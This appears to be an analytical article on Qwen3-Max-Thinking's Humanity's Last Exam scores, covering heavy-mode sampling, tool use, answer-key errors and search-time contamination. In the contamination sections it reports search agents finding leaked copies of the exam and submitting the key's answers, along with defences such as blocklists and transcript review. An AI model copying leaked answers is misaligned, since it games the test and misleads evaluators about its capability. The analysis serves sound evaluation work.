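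The comparison may have come from Alibaba's press material. Both reports pair the 58.3 with the same two rivals and then quote 91.5 on the olympiad-level mathematics test. Both also mention 36 trillion training tokens and more than 200,000 models derived from the Qwen series, neither of which is in the launch post. Alibaba may also have published the comparison as a chart, since the post calls its table "a more comprehensive set" of scores, which implies that a shorter selection came before it.

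The 91.5 has the same problem as the 58.3, because it is also a heavy-mode score. The QbitAI article calls it the best of all the models, but Alibaba's model beat GPT-5.2-Thinking only in heavy mode. In the standard setting it scored 83.9, below GPT-5.2-Thinking's 86.3.

VentureBeat described heavy mode and quoted its results on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, but did not report the 58.3. It took its HLE scores from the launch table, so its readers saw the fairer of the two comparisons. However, VentureBeat did not mention that the models may have answered different question sets.

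### Which score to quote

There is a reasonable case for citing 58.3. It is the best result Alibaba reported for the system, and a user with a difficult research question may care more about a correct answer than about the cost. Alibaba named heavy mode in the post and kept its results out of the main table. Other developers had also publicised their best multi-attempt scores, as xAI did with Grok 4 Heavy.

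That case would be stronger if it were clear that customers can use heavy mode. Alibaba Cloud's copy of the post says the tool-use features are available in Qwen Chat, but does not say the same of test-time scaling. Its sample code for developers turns on ordinary thinking and has no option for heavy mode. The post also omits the number of attempts and rounds per question, so readers cannot estimate the cost of reaching 58.3%.

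The argument for using 49.8 is that it is more comparable to the scores listed beside it. Alibaba used it in its own comparison with the four rivals, and in February the Qwen team listed 49.8, but not 58.3, in the table for its next model. Zoom also lists only 49.8, even though it includes heavy-mode scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 49.8 is the right score to compare with 45.5 and 45.8, with a caveat about the question set. Its 58.3 used extra computation, so it should be compared with the scores of other systems that did the same. The table below pairs the scores this way.

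| Tools | Computation | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without | Ordinary | 30.2 | Gemini 3 Pro: 37.5 | −7.3 |
| Without | Extra | 36.5 | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 41.0 | −4.5 |
| Without | Extra | 36.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 36.6 | −0.1 |
| With | Ordinary | 49.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 45.8 | +4.0 |
| With | Ordinary | 49.8 | GPT-5.2-Thinking: 45.5 | +4.3 |
| With | Extra | 58.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 50.0 | +8.3 |
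| With | Extra | 58.3 | Kimi K2 Thinking, heavy mode: 51.0 | +7.3 |

Alibaba's model led in every comparison with tools and in none without them. The last row is probably the fairest comparison for the 58.3 score, because both models ran in a heavy mode and both scores appear to be text-only. The 7.3-point lead there is nearly five standard errors, so the chance selection of questions does not explain it. The two companies may still have used different search tools and very different amounts of computation.

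## How tools and heavy mode raised the score to 58.3

Alibaba's published scores split the 58.3 into four parts:

30.2 (no tools) + 19.6 (tools) + 6.0 (repeated attempts) + 2.5 (multi-round method) = 58.3

The last two parts are calculated from a baseline of 55.8, which Alibaba Cloud's launch post gives as the score with tools and ordinary parallel sampling. Tools raised the score more than twice as much as both parts of heavy mode together. The sizes of the parts depend slightly on the order in which tools and heavy mode are added, because heavy mode added 8.5 points with tools but only 6.3 without them.

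### The tool loop

A model with tools works in a loop. It reasons about what it still needs to know, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it is ready to answer. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes the smaller search agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, writes a run as a sequence:

thought 0, action 0, result 0, thought 1, action 1, result 1, …, last thought, answer

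Each thought and action depends on everything before it. Qwen3-Max-Thinking follows the same general pattern. According to TestingCatalog, a site that covers new AI products, the model can call tools while reasoning, including one that reads web pages.

Alibaba has not published a record of its model answering an HLE question, but a run on the exam's hummingbird question might go as follows. The model can define a sesamoid bone but can't give the number of paired tendons the one in the question supports, so it searches for the bone together with the tail muscle. One result is a paper on bird anatomy, but the extract doesn't include the number, so the model opens the paper and finds the passage on the tail. It then works out whether the paper counts tendons on one side or both, perhaps checks a second source, and answers.

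Every result stays in the sequence, so a long run can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's window is 262,144 tokens. Tongyi DeepResearch had about half that and could make up to 128 tool calls per question. To save space, it can keep a running report and continue from only the question, the report and the latest result.

*WebResearcher* (2025) tested this kind of summarising on HLE. An agent that kept its full history scored 25.4, while one that was trained on the same data but periodically summarised its findings scored 28.8. *IterResearch* (2025), which also uses a running report, attributes its advantage on HLE to filtering out errors and irrelevant text that would otherwise build up. Alibaba has not said whether Qwen3-Max-Thinking summarises its work within a single run, but heavy mode applies the same idea between rounds.

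### How Alibaba trained the model to use tools

Alibaba first fine-tuned the model on tool use, which normally means training it to imitate good examples. It then trained the model further on varied tasks, using rule-based and model-based feedback. Rule-based feedback comes from a fixed check, such as whether a number matches the known answer or a program passes its tests. Model-based feedback comes from another model that grades the work, which is useful when no simple check exists. The launch post does not describe the tasks or how Alibaba combined the two kinds of feedback.

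The Tongyi report describes similar training in more detail. The team began with complete runs by other open models and kept only the good ones as examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Searching earned no reward in itself, so the agent had a reason to search only when it improved its chance of a correct answer. The team left out problems that the agent always solved or always failed, because it could learn nothing from them. For much of the experimentation, the team used an offline copy of Wikipedia because live web tools were slow, expensive and unreliable. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's training may have differed in any of these details.

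### What each tool can add

Search helps most with questions that depend on an obscure fact, like the hummingbird one. It can also find a theorem or formula that the model then has to apply. The code interpreter can carry out a long calculation accurately, count all the cases in a combinatorics problem, or test a conjectured formula on small numbers. Mathematics is the exam's largest subject, so code could help with many questions, even though the exam's makers tried to avoid purely computational ones.

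The model can also use the tools together. In an example from 36Kr, the model looks up a classical Chinese essay and then runs code to replace one character throughout the text with the character for "meow". An exam question might similarly require the model to find a table of data and then calculate something from it.

The third tool, memory, probably adds little to the score. Alibaba presents it mainly as a way to personalise replies, and HLE questions are unrelated to one another.

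Alibaba has not published scores with only search or only code, so it is unclear how many of the 19.6 points came from each. Some of those points could also have come from searches that found the exam's answers.

### Parallel sampling and voting

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to ask it several times and take the most common answer. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) notes that such a vote can reduce errors if the attempts are at least partly independent. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each attempt has a probability p of being right. With three independent attempts, the vote is right if at least two of them are:

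P(vote is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.6, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so a 60% chance rises to 64.8%. If p is 0.4, it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so a 40% chance falls to 35.2%. With nine attempts, the chances become 73.3% and 26.7%.

On an exam with equal numbers of these 60% and 40% questions, the model would average 50% with or without voting, because its gains on the questions it usually gets right would equal its losses on the others. Voting raises a total score only if the gains outweigh the losses.

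HLE is more favourable to voting than this example, because most of its questions ask for a short answer. Wrong attempts at these questions may all differ from one another, in which case the right answer can win with well under half the votes. Suppose again that each of three attempts has a 40% chance of being right, but no two wrong attempts ever agree. When exactly one attempt is right, there is a three-way tie, and a random choice among the answers is correct a third of the time:

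P(vote is right) = 0.352 + 0.432 × ⅓ = 0.496

The chance now rises from 40% to 49.6%. Real exams fall somewhere between the two cases, since a model often repeats the same mistake.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found a pattern closer to the second case. It ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 up to four times on questions about a collection of documents. Voting helped most where single-run accuracy was lowest, apparently because those answers varied more from run to run.

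Voting has helped some models more than others on HLE. In *ParallelMuse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four models search and eight attempts at each of 157 text-only questions. Voting added 7.0 points to GPT-OSS-120B's score, 1.6 to Tongyi DeepResearch's, 1.1 to DeepSeek-V3.1's and nothing to GPT-OSS-20B's. They explain that when a search agent can reach many different answers, the right one may appear in only a small minority of attempts.

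Voting also stops helping beyond a certain number of attempts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *PaCoRe* with a small model on the HMMT mathematics competition. A single attempt scored 75.4, a vote among four scored 82.3 and a vote among 16 scored 85.9, but a vote among 256 scored only 84.7. By then the most common answer to each question had largely settled.

#### Other ways to combine attempts

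A model can also write its own final answer based on the attempts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes two versions of this. In one, the model receives only the final answers, without the evidence behind them. In the other, it receives a summary of each attempt, which requires an extra model call per attempt, and it cannot recover anything the summary omits.

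Alibaba says only that the baseline score of 55.8 came from "standard parallel sampling and aggregation". If that means a majority vote, a method in which the model reads its earlier work should beat it fairly easily. If the model already read and combined its attempts in the baseline, the extra 2.5 points are more impressive.

The most that any such method can gain depends on how often at least one attempt is right. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 32.9% over three runs but answered 45.9% of the questions correctly in at least one. Choosing a correct answer whenever one of the runs had produced it would therefore have added 13.0 points. The agent's heavy mode added 5.4 points, though it may have used a different number of attempts.

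### Alibaba's multi-round method

Alibaba's objection to adding more parallel attempts is that they often repeat the same reasoning. Its heavy mode makes fewer attempts at once and spends the saved computation on further rounds:

1. The model makes a limited number of attempts at the question in parallel.
2. It extracts the main findings from them, a step Alibaba calls "take-experience".
3. It works on the question again with those findings in front of it, so that it does not have to derive them again and can concentrate on what is still uncertain.
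4. It repeats the process for more rounds and then gives a final answer.

Suppose three attempts at a counting problem reach the same general formula but differ on one special case. A vote would compare only the three final answers. A good summary would keep the shared formula and mark the special case as unresolved, so the model could settle it in the next round, perhaps by running code.

Summaries also make room for more of the earlier work. According to the Tongyi report, the full records of just two or three search agents can exceed the context window. Li and colleagues found that their summaries cut the text needed for the final step by up to 99%.

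Alibaba reports that its method beat parallel sampling on all five benchmarks it listed, using roughly the same number of tokens. The table also includes scores from the standard setting, to show how much of the gain came from repeated attempts and how much from the new method.

| Benchmark | Standard | Parallel sampling | Heavy mode | Gain from parallel sampling | Further gain from heavy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
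| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| HLE without tools | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

On HLE with tools, about 70% of heavy mode's gain came from parallel sampling, which other developers were already using. Even without the new method, Qwen3-Max-Thinking would have scored ten points above Gemini 3 Pro's 45.8. Of the five benchmarks, only LiveCodeBench gained more from the new method than from parallel sampling. Two correct programs can look quite different, which makes it hard to choose an answer by simple vote.

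### Is the 2.5-point gain larger than chance?

If the model answered the 2,158 text-only questions and the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between 55.8 and 58.3 would be 1.5 points. The 95% interval for this 2.5-point gain would run from about −0.5 to 5.5, so chance could explain the gain. The 6.0-point gain from parallel sampling is about four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

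As in the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, treating the errors as independent overstates the uncertainty, since both runs covered the same questions. If d is the share of questions on which only one run was right, and n is the number of questions, then

standard error of the difference ≈ √( d / n )

Alibaba has not published d, the share of questions on which the two runs differed, but Tongyi DeepResearch's results suggest its rough size. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 32.9% over three runs and answered 45.9% of questions correctly at least once, so two of its runs differed on 13% to 26% of the questions on average. If d is in that range, the standard error is 0.8 to 1.1 points, and the 2.5-point gain is 2.3 to 3.2 standard errors. The gain would fail the usual 95% test only if d were above about 35%.

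All five scores rose, which is some further evidence that the new method helps. If it made no difference, the chance of that happening would be 1 in 32. However, Alibaba chose which benchmarks to report and may have left out less favourable ones. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and on HLE it could easily be one point or four.

### Comparable methods tested on HLE

Several published methods also pass findings from one set of attempts to a later step. The table shows their HLE results beside Alibaba's. The questions and tools differ between rows, so only scores within the same row are comparable.

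| Method and model | Questions | Single attempt | Parallel baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy mode, Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Probably text-only, with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Heavy mode, Tongyi DeepResearch | Text-only, with tools | 32.9 | – | 38.3 |
| ParallelMuse, Tongyi DeepResearch | 157 text-only, with search | 38.5 | 40.1 | 52.2 |
| PaCoRe, 8-billion-parameter model | Text-only, no tools | 9.3 | – | 16.0 |
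| Recycling Search Experience, Qwen3-30B | 100 text-only mathematics, no tools | 24.0 | 33.4 | 44.8 |

#### One round of reports

Tongyi DeepResearch's heavy mode has only one round of research. Several agents work on the question separately, and each writes a report. A model then reads the reports and produces the answer. If the reports leave something unresolved, no agent investigates it further.

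ParallelMuse, also from Tongyi Lab, has a similar final step. Each report records how the agent divided up the problem, which tools it used, what it found and how it reached its answer. The model that reads the reports has instructions not to treat agreement as proof, so it can choose a well-supported answer that only one agent reached. This produced 19 more correct answers than a majority vote with Tongyi DeepResearch (82 against 63, out of 157), but only four more with GPT-OSS-120B. ParallelMuse also restarts some of the agent's attempts from uncertain points, so the reports do not account for the whole gain.

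#### Several rounds

PaCoRe, from the Chinese AI company StepFun, can run several rounds, but it passes on only the final conclusions of each attempt and discards the reasoning. Hu and colleagues published the number of tokens used per question, which Alibaba did not. On HLE, the score rose from 9.3 with 35,000 tokens to 13.0 with 196,000, 14.6 with 694,000 and 16.0 with 1.45 million. The full method used about 41 times as many tokens for 6.7 more points, more than half of which came from the first increase in tokens.

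PaCoRe's model was also specially trained to combine attempts. Without that training, it often ignored the earlier attempts at programming problems and started from scratch. Alibaba has not said whether it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking specifically for heavy mode.

*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month, presents the closest match to Alibaba's description. After each round, the model writes down conclusions it treats as established and approaches that failed. The system removes near-duplicates and puts the remaining notes in the prompt for the next round. In the main tests, the model made 32 attempts in each of four rounds. The total of 128 equaled the number of attempts in the majority vote used for comparison.

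On 100 HLE mathematics questions, the average score per attempt rose from 24.0 in the first round to 39.9, 43.0 and 44.8 in the next three. The vote among 128 independent attempts scored 33.4. Part of the improvement came because fewer attempts ran out of room before reaching an answer. But when Wang and colleagues counted only completed attempts, the method still helped on hard problems.

Their explanation is that an independent attempt has to find every step of a solution. If a solution needs four steps and an attempt has an even chance of finding each one, only one attempt in 16 will find all four. But several attempts may find different steps, and notes can combine these for the next round. A vote can't combine steps because it compares only finished answers.

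The method beat voting by 11.4 points on the HLE mathematics questions, compared with the 2.4 points Alibaba reported on HLE without tools. The gap is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used a much smaller model and only 100 questions. Their results on other benchmarks were closer to Alibaba's, with an advantage of 3.9 points on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with Alibaba's 3.4, and 2.0 points on a difficult subset of GPQA, compared with Alibaba's 2.5 on GPQA.

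#### Does reflection beat plain voting?

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about two other methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own work and tries again. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven model calls, including the original answer, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent attempts. Both methods did worse than voting when they used the same number of tokens. The tests used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

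Wang and colleagues' results agree with this. On HLE mathematics questions, Self-Refine scored only 26.2, compared with 33.4 for voting. The method that beat voting shared findings among many attempts, while Self-Refine kept revising one. A model that criticises a single answer may miss its own mistake or never consider a different approach. Alibaba describes its method as "iterative self-reflection", but the method begins with parallel attempts, so the model can draw on more than one line of reasoning.

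These studies make Alibaba's result believable. They also suggest that if a summary records a false conclusion as established, every attempt in the next round may build on it, whereas independent attempts might avoid the error. Wang and colleagues list better control of wrong or conflicting notes as future work.

### What Alibaba left out

The launch post omits the number of attempts and rounds, the tokens used per question, how heavy mode chooses its final answer, and whether the model could use tools in every round. It also doesn't compare token use in heavy mode and the standard setting. Without these details, nobody outside the company can repeat the 58.3 run.

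The published prices allow only a rough estimate of the cost. According to VentureBeat, output from the model cost $6 per million tokens at launch, and a web search cost one cent. If heavy mode used as many tokens per question as PaCoRe did, between 196,000 and 1.45 million, the output would cost about $1.20 to $8.70 per question, or roughly $2,500 to $19,000 for the text-only subset. Searches and the text the model reads would add to this. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists higher prices for long inputs, up to $15 per million output tokens. The true cost could be well outside this range, because PaCoRe used a different model without tools.

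Later documentation also gives no sign that customers could switch on heavy mode. Alibaba Cloud's *Web search*, a page last updated on 31 March 2026, explains how developers can turn on the tools for the January version of the model. Its more thorough search option, "agent_max", only adds the ability to read web pages and is not heavy mode. The page lists no setting for repeated attempts or rounds, though a page about search might not mention one.

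A developer could still build something similar by calling the model several times, asking it to summarise its findings and including the summary in the next prompt. Wang and colleagues have released code for their version. The developer's results could differ from Alibaba's because the developer would have to guess Alibaba's prompts, how many attempts it used and when it stopped.

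## Wrong answers in the exam and answers leaked on the web

Errors in HLE's answer key lower the scores of good models. Web search can inflate scores, because a model that finds the exam online can copy answers it could not have worked out. Alibaba's 58.3 could therefore be too low or too high.

### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, checked the official answers to 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse used its literature agent, Crow, and independent experts, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's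 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%, or roughly 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review and report that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The share rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting errors. Disagreement also doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because the dissenting expert may be mistaken.

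The makers' filter, which kept questions that models had failed, helps to explain why the error rate is so high. A model "fails" a question with a wrong key even when its answer is right. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The models correctly answer 80% of the other 950 and never match a wrong key. Then:

- sound questions that pass the filter: 950 × 0.2 = 190
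- questions with wrong keys that pass: 50
- share of wrong keys after the filter: 50 / 240 ≈ 21%

In this invented example, the filter raises the error rate from 5% of all submissions to 21% of those that pass. The brief human review that followed could easily miss such errors.

### Alibaba's check of all 2,500 questions

In February, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a much larger check, *HLE-Verified*, with a corrected version of the whole exam. They all work at Alibaba, and several belong to the Qwen team, which developed Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They split each question into three parts: the problem, the final answer and the contributor's worked solution.

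In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each part was sound. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Repeated failure by strong models was a reason to recheck a question, but the team did not treat agreement among the models as proof that the key was right. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision and passed a question only if they had positive grounds to accept both the problem and the answer. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

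The second stage dealt with questions that looked flawed but repairable. Two independent teams of experts each proposed repairs to the problem, then the solution, then the answer. Models generated further repairs and checked the results for consistency. Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible so that each question still tested the same thing. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

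The other 689 questions remain uncertain but are not necessarily wrong. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle what is correct. They were cautious with subjects that have looser conventions and put questions they could not confirm in the uncertain group.

One corrected question is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes the next token, and the larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is

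r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the proposed token. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original key gave a rate below 1, because a graphics processor may run the two calculations in slightly different ways and produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since identical models give identical probabilities and the ratio is 1.

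An engineer who has run this check on real hardware might still defend the original answer, because the correction treats the question as one about the algorithm rather than the machine. Other corrections are harder to dispute. One medical question is about the site of damage in a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer was the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

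The errors extend beyond the subjects that FutureHouse examined. Among questions that did not pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers and 36.8% of the mathematics answers to be wrong.

### Scores on the corrected exam

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, averaging five runs for each. They do not state whether the models had tools, but they almost certainly did not, because the scores on the original exam are close to the no-tools scores that developers had published. The last three columns cover only questions whose problem or answer the team had changed.

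| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.2 | 7.78 | 18.99 | 48.93 | 29.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 | 46.8 | 7.85 | 20.03 | 50.16 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.3 | 9.95 | 14.44 | 52.48 | 38.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 | 38.8 | 8.80 | 14.20 | 48.16 | 33.96 |
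| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 8.20 | 14.2 | 48.48 | 34.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.90 | 36.4 | 11.50 | 7.87 | 47.45 | 39.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.94 | 29.0 | 9.06 | 8.25 | 43.07 | 34.82 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking had one of the smallest gains from the corrections, and GPT-5.2's lead over it grew from 3.4 points to 5.1. Gemini 3 Pro's lead barely changed, going from 10.4 points to 10.0. Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same two scores on the original questions, 30.0 and 14.2, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

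#### How many answers were wrong

Fewer than 1,143 of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, because many had an error only in the worked solution. The judge that marks HLE doesn't receive the worked solution, so correcting that alone cannot change a score.

The table allows a rough estimate of how many revisions could affect scores. If performance on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the gain on the whole exam comes entirely from the changed ones:

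share of questions changed ≈ gain on the whole exam / gain on the changed questions

For Gemini 3 Pro this is 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%. The figure is also 26% for four other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and 29% for DeepSeek V3.2. About a quarter of the text-only questions, or some 560, therefore seem to have had their problem text or answer changed. The number of wrong answers is lower, because some of the changes fixed notation or unclear wording. In computer science, for example, formatting errors made up 94.6% of the faults in the problem texts.

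#### Why the corrected questions look easy

On the same estimate, Qwen3-Max-Thinking answered about 35% of the unchanged questions correctly, compared with 48.48% of the corrected ones. All seven models did better on the corrected questions than on the rest, although Gemini 3 Pro did so by only about one percentage point.

The makers' filter is a likely cause. It admitted questions with correct answer keys only if they were hard, but it could also admit easy questions whose keys were wrong. Once someone corrects the key, such a question is easy to get right.

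The corrections may favour the answers models tend to give. The models that proposed repairs had access to earlier models' responses, and experts may have accepted plausible repairs too readily. If so, the corrected exam would overstate the models' accuracy. Experts made the final decisions and used the models' output only as supporting evidence, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

#### What the retest adds to the launch scores

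Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 30.0 on the original questions in the test by Zhai and colleagues, who used only text questions. That is almost the same as the 30.2 without tools in Alibaba's launch table. If the 30.2 had covered the full exam, a model that cannot see images would have needed about 35% on the text questions to reach it. The match is therefore strong evidence that Alibaba's launch scores also cover only the text questions.

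Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.42 in this test, 2.9 points above the 37.5 that Google had published without tools. If its score with tools rose by the same amount on text-only questions, it would be 48.7, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead in the standard setting would shrink from 4.0 points to about one. But leaving out the image questions may not account for all of the 2.9 points. GPT-5.2 scored about a point lower here than OpenAI had reported, so differences in testing also affect scores.

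### How wrong keys limit a good score

Take an exam of 100 questions, 15 of which have wrong keys. A solver who gets every question right scores 85, unless a correct answer happens to be marked as a match. A solver who is right on 60% of the questions scores about 51. In general, if a is the solver's accuracy on sound questions, w is the share of wrong keys and m is the chance of matching a wrong key, then

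measured score = a(1 − w) + m × w

For short answers, m should be close to zero, because a solver would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

The exam makers' estimate of expert disagreement, 15.4% for the public questions, gives a rough value for w. With m at zero, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 58.3 corresponds to 58.3 / 0.846, or about 69% of the sound questions. Its 49.8 becomes 59%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 45.8 becomes 54%. Wrong keys therefore lower every score and slightly narrow the gaps between them. They favour one model only if the models handle the faulty questions differently.

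If a model can look up the answer key, it can match wrong answers as easily as right ones, so m rises and the limit of 85 no longer holds.

### How a search can return the exam's answers

The exam's official copy on Hugging Face is gated, so users must request access. Several people with access have uploaded copies without the gate. The exam also carries a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers keep test questions out of their training data, but some people remove it from their copies. Research papers and blogs that quote sample questions can also reveal answers.

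A model can find the answer key without looking for it. A difficult question usually contains an unusual phrase that is sensible to search for, and the best match may be a copy of the question itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 Scale AI study by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, uses its title's phrase for cases where a search returns clues that come from the test. It describes a search agent that found a copy of HLE, compared the key with its own answer, and submitted the answer from the key.

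Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on HLE in May and June 2025. They recorded every web address the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". This flagged between 3.3% and 3.5% of the questions for each agent (84 of 2,500 for Sonar Pro). The check misses copies on other sites or under other names, and it could match unrelated pages because "hle" also occurs in words such as "athlete".

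The agents did better on the flagged questions than on the others, by more than 10% for Sonar Pro and 20% for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is small:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

The leak could have added at most 3.4 points, even if the agents would have missed every flagged question without it. Search as a whole had a much larger effect, roughly tripling Sonar Deep Research's score.

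Hugging Face may not be the only source of leaks. In another test, the researchers limited the agents to pages from before the exam's release, and scores on HLE fell again, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. The questions should be answerable without later pages, so some of those pages may have contained exam material. But the filter relied on dates in each page's metadata and may also have removed legitimate sources.

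The risk also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3.4% is therefore hard to apply to Alibaba's model, which used a different search tool more than six months later.

### Leaked answers found by an Alibaba agent

A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined every step that Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent took on 149 medical questions from HLE. The research team included members of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. The study separated three kinds of leak: the agent saw only a web address that points to a benchmark, opened a page with the question's text or source, or opened a page with both the question and its answer. The table shows how often the agent was right in each case, with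 counts calculated from the published percentages.

| What the agent found | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 77 | 16 |
| A benchmark address only | 66 | 18 |
| The question's text or source, but not the answer | 3 | 0 |
| The question and its answer | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row gives clear evidence of copying. The agent scored 27% when a benchmark address appeared in its search results and 21% when none did, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. Results on five other medical benchmarks were mixed, so a suspicious address in a search log does not show that a model copied the answer.

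The agent answered 23 of the 149 questions correctly without web search and 37 with it. The three leaked answers explain at most three of the 14 extra correct answers. If the agent would otherwise have missed all three, the leaks raised its score by 2.0 points, from 22.8% to 24.8%.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. That seems to be the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions with no sign of a leak. But the comparison includes the 66 questions where the agent saw only a web address, and they also find that addresses alone do not reliably help. Two points is a better estimate for these questions, although the automatic check for leaked answers may have missed some, since it found 83.3% of the leaks when compared with human judgments on another benchmark.

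After seeing a leaked answer, the agent was about nine times as likely to reach the correct answer at a given step, but with only five such steps, the 95% interval is wide, from 2.5 to 32. On a question from another medical exam, the agent found the answer on the study site Chegg and abandoned its own reasoning.

Answers to older tests leak far more often. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a widely copied medical exam. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer most of those 60 questions without the leaked pages.

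### Blocking sites and re-marking answers

The simplest precaution is to block sites that host the exam, as Moonshot AI did with Hugging Face when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. Han and colleagues recommend combining several precautions, because any list of blocked sites will miss some copies. Developers can also search the retrieved pages for the exact text of the questions, have people or models review the logs, and publish the filters they used.

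Anthropic combined blocking with a review when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 64.7% with tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) documents the model, and an online summary of the card describes the procedure for HLE:

1. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE, both in the search tool and in the tool that opens pages.
2. Another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript and flagged any in which the model appeared to have taken an answer from a source about HLE.
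3. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as incorrect.

According to *Section 8*, a summary of the card's appendix, the blocklist checks web addresses for particular pieces of text. It would miss a copy at an address without that text, so the transcript review matters. Marking every confirmed case as incorrect is strict, since the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. The review relies on Claude Opus 4.6 to detect leaks and could still miss an answer on a page that does not mention the exam.

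### Do search agents find answers or confirm guesses?

Even without leaks, a model that answers correctly after a search may have already had the right answer and used the web to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how often this happens.

The researchers first gave each model four attempts at each question without tools. On HLE, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 answered 50.2% of the questions correctly at least once. Tools then added only 8.0 points for Seed 2.0, 5.8 for MiniMax M2.5 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. These gains are much smaller than Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 19.6 points, but they are not directly comparable, because four attempts already produce many correct answers that a single attempt would miss, which leaves less for tools to add.

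They then tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult web-search questions with a fixed library of documents. When they removed every document that supported the correct answer, the models scored an average of 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. After failed searches, the models missed questions they could have answered from memory. The test was harsh because some of the remaining documents resembled useful evidence.

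The search records support the same conclusion. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in a model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time.

To separate memory from search, the researchers built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and with search they scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of web search. People needed about the same effort on both, so the new questions do not seem inherently harder.

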